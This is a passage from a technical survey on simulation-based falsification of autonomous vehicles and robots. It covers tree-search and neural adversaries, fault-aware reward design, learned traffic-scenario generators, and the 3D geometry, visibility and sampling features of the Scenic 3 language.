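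The paper also states that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search needed. This holds for the first and third scenarios, but in the second the share is 43%. The tree search figures are the average of 100 searches multiplied by 100, to reflect the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. The paper mentions no such factor for the network. A single tree search took on average 4.9 million steps in the first scenario, 18,500 in the second and 16 million in the third. Compared with a single search, the network would still be more efficient in the first and third scenarios, by factors of about 6 and 16, but tree search would need far fewer steps in the easy second scenario.

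In the second scenario, the pedestrian walked almost straight on, and the car hit them because it did not react until they were in the road. Koren and colleagues suggest that the car should also monitor the area beyond the curb. In the other two scenarios, they blame the pedestrian, and the crashes give an engineer no reason to change the car.

Both methods have trouble with long runs, in which a failure may depend on many choices in a row. Corso and colleagues describe Go-Explore, which combines the two methods. A tree search first looks for any failure, favouring states it has rarely visited. A neural network then learns to imitate the best sequence and improve on it. In tests on an autonomous vehicle, Go-Explore found failures in long runs more reliably than tree search, even without a miss distance to guide it.

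### Growing a tree through the state space

Testers can use path-planning algorithms to search for failures. Robots use rapidly exploring random trees (RRTs) to find a route around obstacles, and testers can use the same algorithm to find a route from a safe starting state to a crash.

1. Pick a random target state, such as a position and speed for another car.
2. Find the state in the tree that is closest to it.
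3. Choose a disturbance that moves the system from there towards the target. With a black box, this can mean trying several at random and keeping the best.
4. Simulate a short stretch and add the resulting state to the tree.

The tree tends to grow into large unexplored regions because the states at their edges are the closest to many possible targets. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) points out that the algorithm therefore needs no robustness value and can test several requirements at once. It also shows that exploring the outputs over time is not sufficient in general, because two runs can reach the same output at the same moment after different histories, and only one of them may satisfy a requirement about what happened earlier.

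Tuncali and Fainekos had previously searched over the sideways positions of other cars at a few fixed points along the road. Using few points limited the shape of the manoeuvres, but using many made the search space too big, and every simulation lasted equally long. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tuncali and Fainekos, 2019) instead builds a tree in which each node stores the state of the vehicles and their controllers, so extending an eight-second run by one second takes one second of simulated time instead of nine. This advantage disappears if the simulator cannot save and reload its state, because every run must then start from the beginning.

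RRT also depends on a sensible measure of distance. A target 5 m behind a car travelling at 20 m/s is close, but the car cannot easily reach it. Some versions of RRT therefore estimate the time needed to reach the target, or avoid nodes from which the tree has repeatedly failed to grow. Lee and colleagues add that it is unclear how to measure distance when a state mixes many quantities of different types and scales.

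Other planners make the tree smaller. Las Vegas tree search favours extreme disturbances that last a long time. If the pedestrian in the first example kept each choice for ten steps, a run would have $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences instead of $5^{50}$. Multiple shooting simulates many short, separate segments and looks for a chain in which each one ends near the start of the next. It then simulates the chain as one run, and if that run doesn't fail, it repeats the process with a finer grid.

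### Splitting the problem into parts

With four other road users and five choices each, there are 625 combinations at every step. A search that treats each road user separately has to consider only 20 choices. Corso and colleagues describe such a method. It simulates the ego with one other road user at a time, estimates how likely each state is to lead to a failure, and then combines the estimates, for example by taking their average or maximum.

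This can miss failures that need several road users. If a car ahead brakes while cars on both sides block the neighbouring lanes, the ego vehicle may be unable to avoid a collision, although it could avoid any one of the cars alone. To reduce this error, the method runs some simulations with all road users present and learns a correction from them.

A different method separates the driving software from its neural network. The tester runs the search once with a perfect replacement for the network and once with a replacement that is always wrong. If the ego crashes even with perfect perception, for example because an obstacle appears too close to stop, the network isn't the cause. If the ego stays safe even with the worst perception, for example because the obstacle is in another lane, the network's errors don't matter. The tester then needs to search only the remaining situations, where the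 ego is safe with the perfect replacement and fails with the bad one, for images that the network misclassifies.

### Crashes that the car could not avoid

An adversary can almost always cause a crash. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the ego's lane at the last moment. If the reward counts every collision as a success, the search will therefore find many failures that don't reflect how well the ego drives.

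In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used adaptive stress testing to find 25 failures in a scenario where two cars approach a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. A failure meant that the first car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car. In all 25, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car.

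This happened even though the reward already favoured likely disturbances, because a likelihood term depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. In the crosswalk model of Koren and colleagues, pedestrians hold their course on average and have no tendency to avoid cars, so walking into a stationary car is penalised no more than making the same turn on an empty road. Even the model based on radar data had this problem. Lee and colleagues judged some of the sudden manoeuvres in their near-collisions to be rarer than the model predicted, because the simulation left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful.

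The formula for the penalty also affects which failure the search returns. With Koren and colleagues' $\log(1+M)$, one step at three standard deviations gets a penalty of 1.4, while nine steps at one standard deviation get a total penalty of 6.2, even though the two sequences are equally probable if a single quantity varies and follows a normal distribution. The search is therefore biased toward one abrupt movement over several gentle ones, and may not return the most likely failure.

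### Rules about blame and variety

Corso, Du and colleagues tried to exclude unavoidable crashes by using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. The rules define a minimum safe distance and how each road user must respond when the distance is too small. For a car travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle, the safe distance is

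$$v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + \rho a)^2}{2b},$$

where $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ the greatest acceleration during that time and $b$ the minimum braking afterwards. In the study, $\rho$ was zero and $b$ was 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity, which gives 9 m at 11.1 m/s. With a response time of one second and the study's value for $a$, it would be 22 m. The choice of parameters therefore affects which crashes count as the car's fault.

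Under the new reward, a collision counts only if the car responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the run. The researchers trained one adversary with each reward in a test with one pedestrian, then drew 1,000 sequences from each adversary. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new one, it responded improperly at some point in every collision, and for over a quarter of the run in most of them. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

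However, the rules apply to a car's response only once the situation has become dangerous. A car that approaches a crowded crosswalk too fast and then brakes as hard as required would be blameless under them, so this search could miss a failure that more cautious driving would have prevented.

In the test with two cars and two pedestrians, the researchers added a bonus for failures whose trajectories differed from those already found. A pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures. In 4 others, the first car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in the remaining 6, the second car came too close to the first. The bonus revealed two new types of failure, but most of the results were still useless to an engineer because the bonus ignores who is at fault. The researchers tested the two changes separately and left combining them to future work.

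Tuncali and Fainekos look for collisions that the ego could almost have avoided. Their search minimises

$$(1 + s)(v^2 + t^2),$$

where $v$ is the relative speed at impact, $s$ is the share of the vehicle's side that is hit, and $t$ is the shortest time to collision, which is zero in a crash. For a near miss, they calculate $v$ and $s$ as if the vehicles had kept going. A crash at 2 m/s that involves a tenth of the side scores 4.4, and a crash at 15 m/s that involves 60% of it scores 360. The search therefore prefers the gentle crash, which a small change in speed or steering would have prevented. But a car that hits a stationary vehicle at full speed without braking also scores badly, although this is a serious fault. A tester who uses this cost function needs another search to find such failures.

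The survey also cites work that penalises adversarial vehicles for breaking traffic laws. The penalty steers the search away from cars that ram the ego, but also from drivers who run red lights, which the ego has to handle on real roads.

### Adversaries based on recorded driving

A tester can train a neural network on recorded traffic, rather than write rules, and search for dangerous trajectories among those that are plausible under the network. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) summarises several such methods. STRIVE changes trajectories step by step to make them more dangerous while a learned traffic model keeps them realistic. Later methods added physical limits on how vehicles move, and training in which the ego can react. The paper describes a recurring trade-off in which searching only for danger can produce unrealistic behaviour,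 but enforcing strict realism can make the adversary less effective.

*RCG* (2025) argues that two of these methods, CAT and SEAL, focus too much on getting close to the ego or forcing it off its path, and often produce unrealistic adversaries. Its method selects behaviour that resembles the structure of real crashes. This helps because ordinary driving logs contain very few crashes, so a model trained on them learns little about how vehicles behave just before one.

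Several methods start from a collision. *Adv-BMT* (2025) chooses a possible collision as the end of the run, predicts the adversary's motion backwards from it, and discards trajectories that break rules on realistic motion. It covers only vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists. *KG-ASG* (2026) first identifies a type of collision and the vehicles involved, then generates their trajectories. *CCFM* (2026) requires one vehicle to satisfy strict physical constraints for a particular type of collision while the other vehicles react normally to traffic.

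When a method aims for a collision in this way, a high collision rate partly reflects how well the generator works. Testers therefore also need to measure realism, but that measurement can be too noisy to settle a comparison, as it was for Chang and colleagues' learned adversary on the multi-lane highway.

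## Describing scenes in three dimensions

Until 2023, Scenic could describe little more than an object's position on a flat map and one angle for its orientation. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) explain in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* that this flat model kept the syntax simple and the sampling fast. It suited road traffic but not aircraft or underwater vehicles. Indoors, Scenic could not generate a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, because their outlines overlap on the floor plan and Scenic treated the overlap as a collision.

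Version 3 of Scenic gives every position a third coordinate, height. It defaults to zero, so two-dimensional programs still describe the same positions. The larger difficulty is that many phrases that are clear on a map are ambiguous in three dimensions.

### Three angles instead of one

In Scenic, an object's x axis points to its right, its y axis forward and its z axis up. Yaw turns the object about the z axis, pitch raises or lowers its nose by turning it about the x axis, and roll tips it sideways about the y axis. The order matters because each rotation moves the axes for the next. Scenic uses intrinsic rotations, as is usual for aircraft. It applies yaw first, then pitch about the new x axis, then roll about the new y axis.

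Suppose an aeroplane points north and gets a yaw of 90 degrees and a pitch of 30. The yaw turns it to the west, and the pitch then lifts its nose 30 degrees above the horizon. If the pitch instead used the map's fixed east–west axis, the aeroplane would roll, because it already points along that axis. Its nose would stay level and its wings would tilt.

With intrinsic rotations, an author can use yaw and pitch to aim an aeroplane at a landing strip and then add a roll. The roll doesn't change the aim because it turns the aeroplane about the axis it already points along.

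Scenic measures the three angles from the parent orientation. If each $R$ is a rotation matrix, the object's final orientation is

$$R = R_{\text{parent}}\; R_z(\text{yaw})\; R_x(\text{pitch})\; R_y(\text{roll}).$$

By default, an object's parent orientation is that of the global coordinate system. Phrases that place one object relative to another usually replace it with the other object's orientation. For example, `new Object ahead of plane by 100, with roll 180 deg` describes an object 100 m ahead of the plane, facing the same way but upside down relative to it, whatever the plane's orientation.

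Words such as "left" and "above" then follow the reference object instead of the ground, as in an example from Vin and colleagues:

```
objectA = new Object at (1, 2, 3), facing (45 deg, 0, 90 deg)
objectB = new Object left of objectA by 1
objectC = new Object above objectB by 1,
    facing (Range(0,30) deg, Range(0,30) deg, 0)
```

All three objects are 1 m cubes by default. The roll of 90 degrees puts A on its right side, so A's left points straight up. B is therefore above A, with its centre at (1, 2, 5). B inherits A's orientation, so "above B" is a horizontal direction, and C is beside B at the same height.

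Sources disagree about what `facing` does in the last line of the example. Vin and colleagues write that C will face up to 30 degrees away from B, treating the angles as relative to the parent orientation. According to Scenic's current reference, `facing` sets the orientation in global coordinates, so C's direction would not depend on B's. Under that definition, an author can get the intended result by setting the angles directly with `with yaw Range(0,30) deg, with pitch Range(0,30) deg`. If both angles are 30 degrees, C's nose points about 41 degrees away from B's.

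On a slope, Scenic's `with yaw` and `facing` have different effects. `new Car on road, with yaw 15 deg` turns the car by 15 degrees within the plane of the road, so it stays flat on the surface. `new Car on road, facing 15 deg` gives the car a compass direction and makes it level, even on a steep hill. This is sometimes useful, as in Scenic's Mars rover tutorial, where the flag that marks the goal uses `facing (0,0,0)` so that it stands upright on hilly ground.

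### Two ways of facing a target

An aeroplane can face a runway by turning towards it while staying level, or by also lowering its nose until it points at the tarmac. Scenic 2 did not have this ambiguity because it described an object's orientation with a single angle. In Scenic 3, `facing toward` sets only the yaw, while `facing directly toward` sets both the yaw and the pitch.

Vin and colleagues show the difference between `facing toward` and `facing directly toward` with a ball 1.25 m above the ground and two small planes at ground height, one on each side of the ball and 2 m away horizontally. The plane `facing toward` the ball stays level and points underneath it. The plane `facing directly toward` the ball has its nose tilted up by $\arctan(1.25/2)$, or 32 degrees.

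`facing toward` is also useful for objects on the ground. Scenic measures yaw from the parent orientation, so a rover on a hillside stays flat against the slope as it turns and points at its target as closely as the slope allows.

### What "on" means

In Scenic 2, `on` put an object's centre at a random point of a region. This worked on a two-dimensional map, but in three dimensions it would put the lower half of a chair below the floor. Scenic 3 gives each object a base point and puts that on the surface. By default, the base point is the centre of the underside of the object's bounding box, which is the smallest box around the object aligned with the object's own axes. This suits cars and chairs, but a class for paintings could use the centre of the back, so that `on wall` would hang a painting without pushing it into the wall.

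Scenic's *Syntax Guide* also lists a contact tolerance, which is 0.0001 by default, or a tenth of a millimetre if the units are metres. Scenic leaves a gap of this size under an object placed on a surface, because surfaces that touch exactly could count as a collision. If a chair 1 m tall stands on a floor slab whose top is at a height of 5 cm, the chair's centre is at 55.01 cm.

An object can also stand on another object's top surface. By default, Scenic defines the top as every upward-pointing face of the lower object's surface, but a class can define it differently. A chair's default top can include the top edge of the backrest as well as the seat, so an author who wants a cup on the seat may have to define the top more narrowly.

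`on` also makes the object tangent to the surface at the point of contact. In Scenic's tutorial, a cone on a chair with a curved seat tilts to match the seat, although the program specifies no angle. Only the object's base point is sure to touch the surface, so a long car on the crest of a hill may hang above the ground at both ends, and in a dip its bumpers may cut into the road. The Mars tutorial allows objects to collide with the ground, so scenes aren't rejected when rocks and pipes are slightly embedded in it.

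The word `in` still places an object's centre, so an author can put a submarine `in` the volume of an ocean and a boat `on` its surface.

### When two phrases set the same property

In three dimensions, scenario writers often need one phrase to set an object's distance from another object and a second to place it on the ground. Both phrases set the object's position, and Scenic 2 did not allow two phrases to do that. Scenic 3 therefore lets `on` act as a modifying specifier, which adjusts a position that another phrase has set. Scenic allows only one such adjustment per property.

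Both phrases may also propose a parent orientation, and the priorities described earlier decide between them. Scenic 2 had a simpler version of this system, in which a specifier could set a property either firmly or optionally. Two levels were not enough, because `ahead of` and `on` both set the orientation optionally. Scenic's tutorial gives three versions of one object, each with more information than the last:

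| Program | Source of the parent orientation | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| `new Object ahead of plane by 100` | The plane | 3 |
| `new Object ahead of plane by 100, on ground` | The ground | 2 |
| `new Object ahead of plane by 100, on ground, with parentOrientation (0, 90 deg, 0)` | The author's angles | 1 |

Vin and colleagues illustrate the second row with two chairs under a tilted cube in mid-air. One chair is specified only as `below` the cube, so it floats at the cube's angle. The other is also specified as `on floor`, so it stands upright on the floor.

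Priorities also affect how efficiently Scenic samples. The specifier `visible` sets a random position within the ego's view, but only at priority 3, so an explicit `on road` overrides it. For `new Car visible, on road`, Scenic draws the position from the whole road, then checks whether the car is visible, and may reject many scenes. For `new Car on visible road`, it draws the position from only the visible part of the road.

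### Ten metres on an uneven road

Vin and colleagues explain modifying specifiers with two cars on an uneven mountain road, one 10 m behind the other. With `ahead of` alone, the front car can end up inside the hill. With `on` alone, it rests correctly on the road, but the author can't state the distance. In Scenic 3, the author writes both:

```
new Car ahead of rearCar by 10, on road
```

Scenic first computes the position 10 m ahead and then projects it onto the road. `ahead of` measures the 10 m between the bounding boxes, from the front bumper of the car behind to the rear bumper of the car ahead.

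Suppose that both cars are 4 m long and 1.5 m high, with their centres 14 m apart. The rear car stands on level ground, and the road starts to climb 4 m ahead of its centre, gaining 1 m of height for every 5 m of horizontal distance. At the front car's position, the road is 2 m higher than at the rear car. `ahead of` puts the front car at the same height as the rear car, so it is completely buried in the hill. `on` lifts it straight up to the surface and tilts it by 11 degrees to match the slope.

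The cars' base points are still 14 m apart horizontally, but the road between them is longer because it climbs. The distance along the road is $4 + \sqrt{10^2 + 2^2}$, or 14.2 m, which leaves 10.2 m between the bumpers.

The gap can also come out too short. If the rear car is on an upward slope that levels off 4 m ahead, `ahead of` places the front car 10 m along the direction the rear car points, which is in the air above the level road. The projection then drops the front car onto the road. Because part of the 10 m was height, the gap along the road is only about 9.7 m. The stated distance therefore applies before the projection, and the finished scene matches it only approximately.

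These calculations assume that Scenic projects vertically. According to Scenic's reference, an object placed on a surface moves along the average of the directions perpendicular to the surface's faces, weighted by area, unless the object or the region specifies another direction. This average is close to vertical for a map with as many climbs as descents. On a single road that climbs all the way, the average direction is tilted, so the projection also shifts the car along the road. An author can set the object's `onDirection` property to straight up and add a requirement that the final distance lie within a tolerance.

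### Exact shapes

A table's bounding box includes the space between its legs. Adding height to the boxes would therefore not have been enough for the robot vacuum, because the box of a table 75 cm high would still reach down to the floor, and a vacuum under the table would be inside it. A chair pushed in under the table would also overlap the box.

Scenic 3 represents an object's shape as a mesh, a surface made of triangles, and checks whether the actual surfaces intersect. Users can load meshes from standard file formats or use built-in shapes such as boxes, cones and spheroids. The mesh provides the proportions, and the object's width, length and height set its size, so a program can use one table mesh and randomize its dimensions. A mesh file doesn't specify which side of a chair is the front, so users can also set an initial rotation.

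Meshes can also describe regions, and Scenic's *Region Types Reference* distinguishes a mesh's surface from its volume. A volume needs a watertight mesh, one without holes, because otherwise it has no defined inside. The mesh's triangles must also consistently face outwards. Scenic's default program for mesh operations, the 3D modelling tool Blender, tolerates flawed input but can produce microscopic holes. The alternative, OpenSCAD, is more precise but may crash on ill-defined meshes.

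Scenic still supports flat regions, but a solid object can't fit inside one, so Scenic extends the region infinitely up and down when it checks whether an object is inside. A drone 100 m above a flat road region therefore counts as being inside the road. An author who wants to limit the drone's height needs to use a volume or add a requirement on its height.

Containment checks are now exact too. Scenic 2 only checked that all corners of an object were inside the region, so a bus standing across a narrow traffic island would have passed if its four corners were on the road.

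Bounding boxes still determine the distances in phrases such as `left of` and `ahead of`. An object 1 m to the left of an aeroplane is therefore 1 m beyond the line of the wingtip, even if it stands next to the much narrower tail.

### What the ego can see

Scenic 2 treated an object as visible if corners of its bounding box lay within the viewer's field of view. It ignored anything between the viewer and the object, so a car behind a building counted as visible. It could also miss objects that were in plain view. For example, a camera with a 60-degree field of view sees a strip about 5.8 m wide at a distance of 5 m. A 12 m trailer standing across that strip fills the image, but all its corners are outside the field of view.

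Scenic 3 uses ray tracing, which follows straight lines outwards from the viewer and records what they hit first. The Scenic module that performs the check works as follows:

1. It settles the easy cases. For example, an object whose nearest point is beyond the viewer's visible distance is not visible.
2. It computes the direction from the viewer to every vertex of the object's mesh. This gives a range of horizontal and vertical angles in which a ray could hit the object.
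3. It keeps the part of this range that lies within the viewer's field of view. If nothing remains, the object is not visible.
4. It sends rays through the remaining range and keeps those that hit the object.
5. For each other object that can block the view, it discards the rays that hit that object first.
6. If any ray is left, the object is visible.

The second step is harder for sensors that look in all directions. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, often covers a full circle horizontally. Suppose Scenic measures horizontal angles from the front, from −180 to 180 degrees, and a car directly behind the sensor takes up 20 degrees of its view. Half of the car lies between 170 and 180 degrees and half between −180 and −170, so the range from the smallest angle to the largest would cover the whole circle. For an object that crosses only behind the viewer, Scenic measures from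 the back instead, and the range shrinks to 20 degrees. If an object lies both in front of and behind the viewer, as a tunnel would, Scenic does not narrow the range.

A visibility check that uses a finite number of rays can miss small objects. The default density is five rays per degree in each dimension. At 50 m, neighbouring rays are about 17 cm apart, so a pole 10 cm wide can stand between them and count as hidden. Scenario authors can increase the density, let it grow with distance, or set the number of rays directly. Scenic's *Visibility System* suggests 1,920 by 1,080 rays to imitate a full HD camera. Scenario authors can also declare that an object, such as a glass wall, does not block the view.

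One ray is enough for an object to count as visible. A car with only a wing mirror showing past the corner of a building can therefore have the same label as a car in full view. If the labels are for training a neural network, this criterion may be too loose, since the mirror might take up only a few pixels.

Scenic also has a simpler notion of visibility, the visible region, which contains everything within the viewer's range and field of view, regardless of obstacles. It uses this region to narrow down where to sample. In the parked-car program, `visible curb` means the curb within this region, so `spot` may be hidden behind a building. To make sure the ego can see the parked car at the start, the author has to add `require ego can see parkedCar`, which traces rays.

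### Requirements on the order of events

Scenic 2 could require that something always or eventually hold, but not that one event come before another. For the condition that cars A and B enter an intersection after car C, an author had to write an eight-line monitor. In Scenic 3, it takes one statement:

```
require (carA not in intersection and carB not in intersection
         until carC in intersection)
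```

In `X until Y`, X must hold at every step up to the one at which Y becomes true. Scenic 3 also has `next`, for the following time step, and `implies`, for conditions that apply only if another holds. Authors can combine these operators with `always` and `eventually`.

The statement is weaker than the English sentence it translates. It allows cars A and B to enter the intersection in the same step as car C, and it holds even if A and B never enter. An author who wants them to enter must add a statement such as `require eventually carA in intersection`.

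Temporal logic usually describes runs that never end, but simulations do end. Scenic therefore takes the meaning of its temporal operators from RV-LTL, a version of the logic for monitoring finite runs. Besides true and false, RV-LTL has the verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false". If car C hasn't arrived by the last step, the verdict is "presumably false", because the car might still have come later. If car A enters before car C, the verdict is false, because nothing that happens later could undo the violation.

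To support this syntax, Vin and colleagues replaced Scenic's parser, the part of the compiler that reads a program's text. The old parser relied on Python's, which forced unintuitive rules about which operators apply first and often produced error messages that pointed to the wrong line. The new parser uses a formal grammar written for Scenic. While writing the grammar, the group discovered unnoticed ambiguities in the language and made small changes to remove them.

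### A car that appears late

Vin and colleagues combined exact visibility and a temporal requirement to generate labelled images for a self-driving car. The ego approaches an intersection where it has to yield, and another car is about to cross in front of it. The ego's perception system must detect the crossing car early enough for the ego to brake. The images come from the robotics simulator Webots, and each needs a label for whether the crossing car is visible.

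The program places each car at a random position on its road ahead of the intersection. Several buildings stand along the crossing road and block the view, with some randomness in their positions and angles. Others stand at random places behind that road to vary the background. The most difficult cases for a perception system are those in which the crossing car appears late, so the program keeps only these:

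```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

This line discards every run in which the ego sees the other car before the two are within 75 m of each other. It has an effect only if the ego's visible distance is more than 75 m. With the default of 50 m, the ego would never see a car farther away than that, so the condition would hold whether or not a building was in the way.

In the paper's illustrated run, the crossing car is hidden at 2 seconds, visible at 2.5 and 4 seconds, and hidden again at 4.5 seconds. The second disappearance does not violate the requirement, which no longer applies once the cars have come close to each other.

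Scenic 2 would have labelled the image at 2 seconds "visible", because the car was within the ego's field of view and its visibility check ignored the buildings. A network trained on such images would learn to report a car where the picture shows only a wall. In a test set, a network that correctly reported no car would be marked wrong. Users of earlier versions had to find and remove these images by hand.

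The older visibility model would also have caused Scenic to discard the runs the author wanted. Even with the right temporal operator, Scenic would have treated a car 90 m away behind a building as seen and rejected the run. In most of the remaining runs, the crossing car would have started outside the ego's field of view.

Vin and colleagues do not report how many labels would have been wrong, and they do not train a network on the images, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The labels also depend on which objects the Scenic program and its world model describe. In this study, the program created the buildings. If a simulator's map contains buildings or trees that are not described, no ray can hit them, and a car behind them still counts as visible.

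### Running older programs in version 3

Most two-dimensional programs need only small syntax changes for Scenic 3, but some describe different scenes there. For example, Scenic's release notes record a correction to `left of`, which previously ignored the size of the reference object. If a program places a car 1 m to the left of another and both are 2 m wide, the cars touch in Scenic 2 because it measures the 1 m from the other car's centre. In Scenic 3, there is a 1 m gap between them, as the documentation had always described.

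Scenic 3 dropped the default rule that the ego must see every object, so an old program for generating training images may produce pictures without any cars until its author adds the requirement. Scenic still has a 2D mode, in which a class can set a single heading as before.

Development has continued since the 2023 release. Scenic has reached version 3.1.1, and the package index PyPI lists a release dated 7 May 2026. Under Scenic's numbering scheme, only a change in the first number may break existing programs, so those written for 3.0 should still run.

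## Sampling and searching scenes in three dimensions

Scenic 3 can describe a toy under a table or a car behind a building, but scenes like these take more computation to sample. The sampler may have to choose more values for each object, each check takes longer, and some of the shortcuts Scenic uses on road maps no longer apply. In 2023, Vin and colleagues left faster methods for three-dimensional scenes to future work.

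### Six values for every object

A car's pose on a flat map has three values (two coordinates and one angle). The pose of an object that can float freely in space has six because it also includes height, pitch and roll. If a search divides each value into five buckets, the car has $5^3 = 125$ combinations and the free object has $5^6 = 15{,}625$. At ten seconds per run, trying each combination once would take 21 minutes for the car and almost two days for the free object. Two free objects have about 244 million combinations.

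VerifAI's cross-entropy and bandit samplers avoid this growth by treating each feature separately, so a free object needs only 30 buckets. But they are weak at finding failures that depend on a combination of values, and such failures also occur in three dimensions. For example, whether a drone clears a cable depends on its height, distance and pitch together.

Drawing yaw, pitch and roll uniformly does not make all orientations equally likely. If an aircraft's pitch is uniform between −90 and 90 degrees, its nose points more than 60 degrees above or below the horizon in a third of the draws, although only about 13% of all directions are that steep. To make every orientation equally likely, a tester has to draw the sine of the pitch uniformly instead.

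Most objects in a scene are constrained, however. The phrase `on floor` fixes a toy's height and tilt, leaving only its two horizontal coordinates and its yaw. An author can therefore remove many dimensions by describing where things normally stand. The space still grows with the number of objects. Sixteen toys on a floor have 32 horizontal coordinates, even ignoring yaw, and dividing each coordinate into five buckets gives about $2 \times 10^{22}$ combinations.

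### What a mesh check costs

For each scene it samples, Scenic must check that no two objects overlap. A room with 30 objects has 435 pairs to check. On a flat map, each check compares two rectangles, but in three dimensions it compares two meshes, and two meshes of 10,000 triangles each have 100 million pairs of triangles. Collision software reduces this number by grouping the triangles into nested boxes and skipping every pair of triangles whose boxes don't touch.

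The software has to check whether one object is inside the other as well as compare their surfaces, because a ball in the middle of a solid block touches none of the block's triangles. Checking containment in a region can be even harder, for example when a program requires an irregular object to stay inside a cave. Scenic passes several mesh operations on to Blender or OpenSCAD, and Vin and colleagues say these operations take a lot of computation.

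Scenic therefore runs quick tests first, which made sampling between 10 and 1,000 times faster. Vin and colleagues do not list the tests, but the usual ones replace each object with a simpler shape. If two chairs each fit inside a ball with a radius of 0.6 m and the balls' centres are 3 m apart, the chairs cannot touch. If two solid boxes each contain a ball with a radius of 0.2 m around their centre and the centres are 0.3 m apart, the boxes must overlap. Only pairs that neither test settles need a comparison of the full meshes.

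The amount of computation saved therefore depends on the scene. Quick tests are enough for nearly every pair of rocks scattered over a plain, but not for a chair pushed in under a table or tools piled in a bin. Exact shapes were meant to make crowded arrangements like these possible.

Physics simulation involves a similar choice. Fokin and Savva (2026), in *VisACD*, note that bounding boxes are efficient for detecting collisions, while the original mesh is more accurate but often requires a lot of computation. Approximate convex decomposition is a compromise that replaces the mesh with a few convex parts, which have no dents or holes. A table becomes a top and four legs, so a robot vacuum can still drive between the legs. Fokin and Savva's program computes these parts on a graphics processor, and in their experiments it produced accurate decompositions with fewer parts than earlier methods.

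Object shapes in Scenic and the simulator also have to match. If Scenic uses the exact mesh of the table and the simulator uses its bounding box, a scene with the vacuum under the table passes Scenic's check but starts with a collision in the simulator. The monitor may then record a failure that the robot's behavior did not cause.

### How many rays to send

Casting more rays makes a visibility check slower but less likely to miss thin objects, which can fit between the rays. At a distance of 50 m, the gap between adjacent rays is about 87 cm with one ray per degree and 17 cm with Scenic's default of five. Nine rays per degree are needed to make the gap narrower than a 10 cm pole.

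The number of rays rises with the square of the density because the rays form a grid. Five rays per degree give 25 rays per square degree, and nine give 81. The number also depends on how much of the view the object fills. At the default density, a car 4.5 m long and 1.5 m high, seen from the side, takes about 220 rays at 50 m and about 20,000 at 5 m. The check therefore casts the most rays at nearby objects, which are the easiest to detect, unless the scenario's author uses Scenic's option to scale the number of rays with distance.

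Many checks need far less work because Scenic first tests whether the viewer can see the object's centre, which takes a single ray. If that point is visible and lies inside the object, the object is visible. This test is enough for a car in the open but not for a table, whose centre is usually in the air between its legs.

According to the documentation, checks on fully hidden objects can be very slow. A plausible reason is that Scenic needs only one unobstructed ray to show that an object is visible, but must rule out every ray to show that it is hidden. In the program with the late-appearing car, the requirement triggers this slow check at every time step while the car is behind a building.

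When checks take too long, Scenic's documentation recommends lowering the density, at the risk of more false negatives. In that program, a false negative would mean that Scenic treats the car as hidden when its front is already showing. Scenic could then keep a run it should have discarded, and an image that shows part of a car would be labeled "not visible".

### Pruning without a road map

Scenic 3's documentation of the pruning module lists two of the four rules from the 2022 paper, those on containment and on the angle between two objects. It omits the rules on narrow roads and reachable starting points.

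The containment rule is the easiest to extend to three dimensions, because its definition needs only a region and a container. A round drone 60 cm across and 20 cm high has a shortest distance of 10 cm from its centre to its surface. In a room of 5 by 4 by 2.5 m, the rule would therefore keep the centre 10 cm from the walls, floor and ceiling, which removes 16% of the volume. But a drone that flies level needs 30 cm of space at the sides, so about 18% of the remaining draws would still fail. The rule can use the larger distance only if the drone is known never to tilt onto its side.

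The rule on angles does not carry over, because it needs a map of polygons that each have one direction. Traffic lanes provide such a map, but a kitchen, a hillside or open airspace does not. The rule on narrow roads does not carry over either, because it depends on the width of road polygons.

The reachability rule limits starting points to the distance an object can cover at top speed. It would work for a drone, but it would prune less. A drone that flies at up to 15 m/s horizontally but climbs or descends at no more than 3 m/s can cover 150 m sideways in 10 seconds but only 30 m up or down. The rule would keep starting points within a ball of radius 150 m, which has more than three times the volume from which the drone could arrive in time. A tighter rule would need separate horizontal and vertical limits.

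Scenic has changed since 2023, but mostly in areas other than sampling three-dimensional scenes. The notes on version 3.1.0 list an interface to the simulator MetaDrive, experimental support for sensors, and the ability to save recorded data directly to files, but no new pruning rules or faster sampling of these scenes. A proposed code change, which the notes do not include, would replace Scenic's collision library with a newer one, Coal. Coal's developers say it is 5 to 15 times faster, but this figure covers only queries that use GJK, an algorithm for convex shapes, so the gain for a whole scene could be much smaller.

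For now, users can save more time by writing their programs differently. If each of 16 toys scattered over a floor has a 90% chance of not overlapping anything, all 16 fit in only 19% of draws, and Scenic repeats the mesh checks for every failed draw. Giving each toy its own part of the floor would avoid most of these failures but would also change the distribution of scenes.

### Objects that have to stay where they are

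Scenic's requirements on a starting scene are geometric, so a scene can satisfy all of them and still collapse once the simulator applies gravity. An object at rest stays upright only if its centre of mass is above the area it stands on. For a single box on a flat table, `on table` ensures this by putting the centre of the box's underside on the table top, so the box may stick out over the edge but doesn't tip.

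Stacks are less reliable, because a tower can fall even when the centre of each box is above the box directly below it. For example, if three equal boxes are 10 cm wide and each is 4 cm to the right of the one below, the upper two together have their centre of mass 6 cm to the right of the bottom box's centre. This is 1 cm past the bottom box's edge, so the tower falls. If the centre of each upper box instead lands at a uniformly random point on the box below, with their sides parallel, about 23% of three-box towers will fall.

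A tower of boxes that falls over can mislead the search as well as spoil the scene, because the sampler records the position it chose while the robot encounters boxes scattered over the floor. An engineer looking for a pattern in the error table would then be comparing values that no longer describe what happened.

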